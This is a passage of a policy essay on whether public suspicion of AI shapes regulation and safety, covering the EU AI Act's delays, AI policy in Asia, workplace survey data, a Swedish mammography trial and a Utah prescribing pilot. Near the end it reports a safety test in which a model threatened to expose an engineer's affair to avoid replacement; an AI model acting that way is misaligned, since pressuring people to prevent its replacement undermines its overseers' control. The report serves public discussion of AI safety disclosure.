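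In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts. Parliament and the Council accepted the later dates in 2026. The technical standards that companies needed were late, dozens of large European firms had asked for a two-year pause, and the American government was pressing the EU to relax its rules on technology companies. A 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had also persuaded many officials that regulation was holding Europe back.

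None of these causes was a change in public opinion. Europeans didn't ask for the delay, and there is no sign that they wanted weaker rules in 2025 than in 2024. The EU seems to have responded to the public when it passed the Act, but to companies and economic worries when it decided how soon to apply it. Compliance dates are a good example of quiet politics because very few voters know them.

Researchers could test the thermostat model's prediction that, if Europeans noticed the delay, their demand for AI regulation rose afterwards. If demand didn't rise, Europeans either didn't notice the delay or didn't mind it.

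### China, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates

Governments in China, Singapore and the UAE promote AI, and people in those countries view it more favourably than Americans do. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in 2025 it set a target of 90% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. Singapore published its first national AI strategy in 2019 and has relied mostly on voluntary guidance for companies. The UAE has had an AI minister since 2017.

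In all three countries, the policy came before chatbots gave most people direct experience of AI, which suggests that the state did more to shape opinion than to follow it. Schools, state media and public services can all present AI as part of national progress. But these governments may have needed to do little persuading, because East Asians were already much less worried about AI than Europeans or North Americans in 2019. Public support could also have encouraged officials to be ambitious.

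China regulates AI as well as promoting it. Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to register many public chatbots and pass security assessments before releasing them, although Trump told CBS that China had no restrictions of the kind he was discussing. The government also controls what chatbots may say about politics. Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulation in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, and they preferred that governments write the rules, which is roughly how China's system works. As in other Chinese surveys, respondents may have answered cautiously.

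Chinese officials sometimes respond to public anger. In September 2020, a magazine described how delivery companies' algorithms set such tight deadlines that riders ran red lights to meet them. The article caused an outcry. Rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in 2022 required platforms to protect workers' rights when assigning jobs and calculating pay. The rules also suited the government, which was already bringing technology companies under control, so the outcry may have affected the rules' content more than their timing.

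Chinese officials seem to respond to public opinion, even without competitive elections, when ignoring it could lead to unrest or damage their careers. In a field experiment, Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help with welfare payments to more than 2,000 Chinese county governments. About a third replied to an ordinary request, and considerably more replied when the writer mentioned possible collective action or a complaint to higher officials. But helping someone claim a benefit is far easier than changing a national AI strategy.

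In a comparable case, Singapore's government promised that data from its COVID-19 contact-tracing app would be used only for tracing, then admitted in January 2021 that the police could obtain it. After public criticism, Parliament passed a law the next month that let the police obtain the data only to investigate serious crimes. Singaporeans are more likely than people in most countries to trust their government to regulate AI, but in this case their trust depended on the government keeping that promise.

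The UAE offers the least evidence of public opinion constraining AI policy. Most residents are foreigners who can't vote but can leave, so the government has to keep skilled workers and investors willing to stay. This is a narrower constraint than winning general approval.

South Korea is an exception because it has competitive elections and a broad AI law even though its public is fairly favourable to AI. The National Assembly passed the law in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026 with a grace period before any fines. The United States, where the public is more fearful of AI, still has no general AI law, which suggests that voters' fear is not the main reason governments regulate AI.

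## Whether suspicion makes AI adoption safer

Even if fear has little effect on national AI laws, it may still make people safer, because they can protect themselves without a law. An accountant who distrusts a chatbot will check its sums, and a hospital with uneasy patients may test a system for longer before relying on it. But suspicion can also make people refuse a tool that would have caught their mistakes.

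The effect of suspicion depends on the kind of safety. In everyday use, safety mostly means checking AI's output when an error would matter. In services such as medicine, it means testing a system before many people depend on it and noticing quickly when it fails. For the most advanced systems, it means developers know what a model can do, can keep people from causing serious harm with it, and can correct it or shut it down.

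Public suspicion could make AI adoption safer in some ways and less safe in others. People who distrust medical AI may check a chatbot's advice with a doctor, which is safer for them. If they also withhold their medical records, as many did under England's care.data scheme, hospitals have less data to test whether a system works. A developer that expects public anger may also not publish an alarming test result, which leaves everyone else less prepared.

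### Well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *A Question of Trust* (2002), her Reith Lectures for the BBC, and in later talks that societies should aim for well-placed trust, not more trust. In her view, people need to trust those who deserve it and refuse to trust those who don't, which requires evidence that someone is competent, honest and reliable at a particular task. For example, we might trust a teacher to teach a child to read but not to drive the school minibus.

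By this standard, the share of a country's people who "trust AI" can't show whether they trust it wisely. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) adds that trust in AI varies with the system, the person and the situation.

How much checking a system needs depends on the stakes as well as on how often it is wrong. If a check catches every error, it is worthwhile when:

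p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, L is the loss if nobody notices, and c is the effort of checking. Suppose a chatbot gets one email summary in 20 wrong, each mistake wastes five minutes, and a check takes one minute. Skipping the check wastes 15 seconds on average, so the check isn't worthwhile. Marta, the pharmacist, has a system that gets only one dose in 1,000 wrong, but a wrong dose puts a patient in hospital for a week. Without checks, patients would spend an average of ten extra minutes in hospital per prescription, so a one-minute check is easily worthwhile, even though her system is more accurate than the chatbot.

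In *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust*, Madalina Busuioc and Martino Maggetti make a similar case about governments' use of AI. They criticise research that looks for ways to make citizens trust AI without asking whether the systems deserve it. An agency that wins people over while its software performs badly has only "manufactured trust". They accept that unconditional distrust can make government less effective, but consider some scepticism crucial to keeping it fair and accountable. Flanders and Nungsari summarise Busuioc and Maggetti's 2026 argument as a case for calibrated trust, which rests on demonstrated trustworthiness, accountability and an awareness of people's vulnerability.

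Calibrated trust is a sensible aim, but citizens can't achieve it alone. Someone who applies for a welfare payment rarely knows how often the agency's software makes mistakes. Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, calls the trustworthiness of AI systems fundamental to democratic governance and to the use of AI. Citizens can't judge whether their trust or suspicion is well placed until somebody measures that trustworthiness and publishes the results.

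### Unchecked use in 47 countries

The best international evidence on everyday use comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. It surveyed 48,340 adults online between November 2024 and January 2025, about 1,000 in each of 47 countries. Of these, 32,352 had jobs and answered questions about AI at work. KPMG sells advice on managing AI and helped pay for the study, but the university's researchers ran the study independently.

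| | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI | 39% | 57% |
| Employees who trust AI at work | 45% | 63% |
| Have some AI training or education | 32% | 50% |
| Employees who use AI at work on most days | 12% | 24% |

Across all 47 countries, 66% of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output at work without evaluating it (24% rarely and 42% at least sometimes), and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

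Gillespie and colleagues don't report these two results separately for advanced and emerging economies, but national figures suggest a large gap. The table below combines trust and training figures from the main study with figures from the University of Melbourne and KPMG's (2025) summary for China and the matching summaries for India, Australia and New Zealand. It also includes American figures from the CHRO Association, a group for heads of human resources.

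| Country | Trust in AI (1–7) | Have AI training | Relied on AI unchecked at work | Made mistakes because of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 5.2 | 64% | 81% | 73% |
| China | 5.0 | 64% | 78% | 73% |
| United States | 3.8 | 28% | 58% | 57% |
| Australia | 3.6 | 24% | 57% | 59% |
| New Zealand | 3.6 | 24% | 51% | 46% |

In these five countries, unchecked use is much more common where people trust AI more, but frequent users also have more chances to skip a check. Suppose two employees each have a 2% chance of skipping the check every time they use AI. The chance of skipping at least one check in n uses is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 55% for 40 uses and 80% for 80. Using AI twice as often could therefore produce a gap as large as the one between the United States and India, even if employees in both countries were equally careful.

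The online samples probably exaggerate the gap too. In India, 87% of respondents had a university degree. Online panels in emerging economies also over-represent younger and richer people, who reported more careless use than others. Gillespie and colleagues found that the main differences between advanced and emerging economies remained after adjusting for age and education, but that adjustment can't fully correct for who joins an online panel.

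Comparing individuals gives a better idea of what trust does. Gillespie and colleagues measured critical engagement, which includes how often employees verify AI's output and consider its limitations. In their statistical model, a one-standard-deviation rise in trust in AI at work was associated with a fall of 0.24 standard deviations in critical engagement. AI literacy, measured by people's ratings of their own knowledge and skill, had a stronger, positive association (0.41). Emerging economies score higher on both trust and literacy, so the two associations could partly cancel out. The researchers warn that these findings are correlational.

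Training doesn't seem to be a simple fix for careless use. Among employees with AI training, 53% engaged critically with AI most of the time, compared with 40% of those without. Yet 63% of the trained employees reported careless or inappropriate use, against 46% of the untrained. A difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI. Trained employees may be better at recognising their own lapses, or they may feel qualified to ignore the rules.

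People in trusting countries probably do use AI output without checking it more often, but nobody has shown that they rely on it too much. The survey didn't ask what the tasks were or how often AI got them wrong, so it can't show whether people checked too little. Reported mistakes don't settle this either, because people who never check may never discover theirs. The survey is also almost two years old, and AI models have become much more accurate since, so skipping some checks may be reasonable now even if it was careless then. Researchers could get a better answer by giving workers in several countries the same tasks with the same planted errors.

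Suspicion doesn't guarantee careful use, either. Only 41% of Americans were willing to trust AI, according to the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but 58% of Americans who used it at work had relied on its output without checking it. Gillespie and colleagues describe the lower trust in advanced economies as "appropriate rational caution". That may be a fair description of people's attitudes, but many of them use AI less cautiously than it suggests.

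Employers' suspicion can also backfire. About half of employees who used AI had put sensitive company information or copyrighted material into public AI tools. The share was 67% where employers had banned generative AI, 56% where they had a policy guiding its use, and 33% where they had neither. Gillespie and colleagues infer that bans may be ineffective. Some employers may have banned AI because their staff were already uploading such material, but the bans hadn't stopped it.

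### Mammography in Sweden

Patients depend less on their own caution than on how a health service introduces an AI system. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A trial there randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent scans with a low or intermediate risk of cancer to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. It also gave the radiologists advice on what they were seeing.

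The researchers checked safety in stages. *Augmentation or erosion* reports the interim results for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the later results for the full trial, in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and AI cut their reading workload by 44%.

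The last stage took longer because the researchers had to wait for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. If AI had led radiologists to miss dangerous tumours, more of these cancers should have appeared. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026) reported 12% fewer of them in the AI group, though the difference could have been due to chance. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. The trial met its main aim of showing that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse.

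Public suspicion of AI is unlikely to explain this caution. The trial began in 2021, before chatbots made AI a common worry, and medical researchers routinely run trials of new methods. They also had a specific reason for doubt, because Lehman and colleagues (2015) had found that earlier software, which marked suspicious areas on mammograms and was widely adopted by American clinics, did not make radiologists more accurate. Professional scepticism based on such evidence is close to what O'Neill means by well-placed mistrust.

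The reason for using AI was mainly practical. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* explains that several countries have too few experienced breast radiologists to keep up double reading. Germany had the same problem, but the study there, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed ordinary screening in which radiologists chose whether to use AI. Germans and Swedes trusted AI about equally in the KPMG and Melbourne study (3.5 and 3.7 out of 7), so trust in AI doesn't explain why only Sweden began with a large randomised trial.

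Caution also delayed the benefits of AI screening. If AI finds 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, a programme that screens a million women a year would find about 1,400 more at screening. Doctors would have found some of these later anyway, and others might never have caused harm. The harm from delay is easy to overlook because, as with the deaths from coal plants that replaced reactors, nobody can identify the people affected. But without the trial, nobody would have known that the benefit was real.

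The trial can't show that keeping a doctor involved always makes AI safe. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, even among trained specialists.

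### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah's staged introduction is much smaller and quicker. In October 2026 the state let Nolla Health's AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

| Patients | Physician's role |
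|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 101st to 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

These stages will catch common errors but not rare ones. If a system makes no serious errors in n patients, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its true rate of serious errors is below about 3/n. That rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 patients without a serious error, or 0.6% after 500. Such rates may be acceptable for an acne cream but not for a drug that can kill.

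The Swedish trial compared outcomes for two groups of patients, whereas Utah's reviews mainly show whether a doctor agrees with the AI. Agreement is weaker evidence because a doctor who has approved 80 sensible prescriptions in a row may check the next one less closely. A comparison group of patients who saw a doctor as usual would show whether the AI's patients did as well.

It is hard to say whether Utah's steps were a response to suspicion. Prescribing normally requires a licensed professional, so the company needed the state's permission. Officials would probably have wanted some medical review even if the public had been enthusiastic. The state had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications. But officials know that one injured patient could discredit the scheme, and they may have set stricter terms because they expected a hostile reaction.

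Attitudes to AI don't explain the difference between the two cases. Americans' average trust score in the KPMG and Melbourne study was 3.8, almost the same as the Swedes', though Utah may differ from the national average. The difference in stakes explains more, since a missed cancer is far worse than a poor choice of acne cream. To isolate the effect of suspicion, researchers could compare the terms of similar pilots in several American states and see whether officials added safeguards after the public objected.

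### Does public concern make advanced AI safer?

Nobody can test the most advanced AI systems by running a trial on 106,000 people and counting how many are harmed. The case for suspicion is that a worried public makes governments and companies more careful before harm occurs. Politicians who fear blame for a disaster will demand safeguards, and companies that fear losing customers or facing new laws will test their models more thoroughly.

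Italy provides some evidence that a suspicious regulator can get a foreign company to change its AI product. In March 2023 the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. Within about a month, OpenAI explained more clearly how it used personal data, gave people a way to object and added an age check, and the authority let ChatGPT return. These changes protected privacy but did not help anyone control a more powerful model.

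One reply is that public concern produces symbolic rules, which let politicians say they have acted but change little. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of some automated hiring tools. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law, because employers had wide discretion over whether it covered their tools. California's law on advanced AI could have a similar weakness, since a company can publish a safety plan that commits it to very little.

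Critics also argue that precaution moves work abroad, perhaps to places with weaker rules. That can happen, but work may also move to places with stricter rules. In 2001 Roger Pedersen, a leading American stem-cell researcher, left for Cambridge in England because he expected more public support for his work there. Britain licensed and inspected all research on human embryos at the time.

Developers of advanced AI can't relocate as easily as biologists, because they depend on huge data centres and scarce chips. The EU's AI Act also applies to models that companies sell in Europe, wherever they build them. In 2024 Apple and Meta held back some AI products from the EU, citing its regulations, and continued developing them in the United States. This delayed the products' arrival in Europe, but there is no sign that it made the models safer or more dangerous. Suspicion in a country that builds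 no advanced AI can therefore delay the technology's use there, but is unlikely to affect how foreign developers control their systems unless the country is a large market.

The objection about disclosure is the most serious. In May 2025 Anthropic published a test in which its model Claude Opus 4, placed in a fictional company, threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. The result made headlines around the world. A competitor that had never run such a test would have had nothing embarrassing to report. If the public punishes companies that look for problems and admit to them, companies have a reason to stop looking or to keep what they find secret.

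Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, with some protection from penalties for unintentional violations. AI developers could have similar protection for reporting near misses, but it would have to exclude deliberate or reckless conduct. A legal duty to report would also help, because a company couldn't avoid bad publicity by staying silent while its competitors spoke up.

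Public concern therefore seems most useful when it leads to the same testing and reporting requirements for every developer, and least useful when it is directed only at whoever has just admitted a problem. British embryo research had shared requirements like these, which inspectors enforced. No country has yet tested whether an equivalent system would work for advanced AI.

### The missing data on harm

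Nobody has comparable national figures on how much harm AI does, so we can't test directly whether countries with more suspicious publics are safer. The best-known public collections of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, depend heavily on news reports.

Differences in press coverage could reverse a ranking of countries by AI incident rate. Suppose a suspicious country has 40 million AI users and 200 reported incidents, while a trusting one has 10 million users and 20 reported incidents. The reported rates are five per million users in the suspicious country and two in the trusting one. But if the suspicious country's press reports half of all incidents and the trusting country's reports only a tenth, the true rates are 10 per million and 20 per million.

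Official reporting may eventually help. From 2027, California is due to publish anonymized summaries of incidents that developers report under its law on advanced AI. But one state's figures won't allow an international comparison, and they will leave out most everyday mistakes.

Even perfect records of accidents would be little help in judging the worst risks. A country could be reckless with advanced AI for ten years without a disaster, while a careful one had several minor accidents. Meltdowns are too rare to show which country runs its nuclear reactors most safely, so engineers study near misses and test how individual reactor parts fail. Researchers could compare AI developers in a similar way, by giving them all the same tests of whether their safeguards work and whether their staff can shut a system down.
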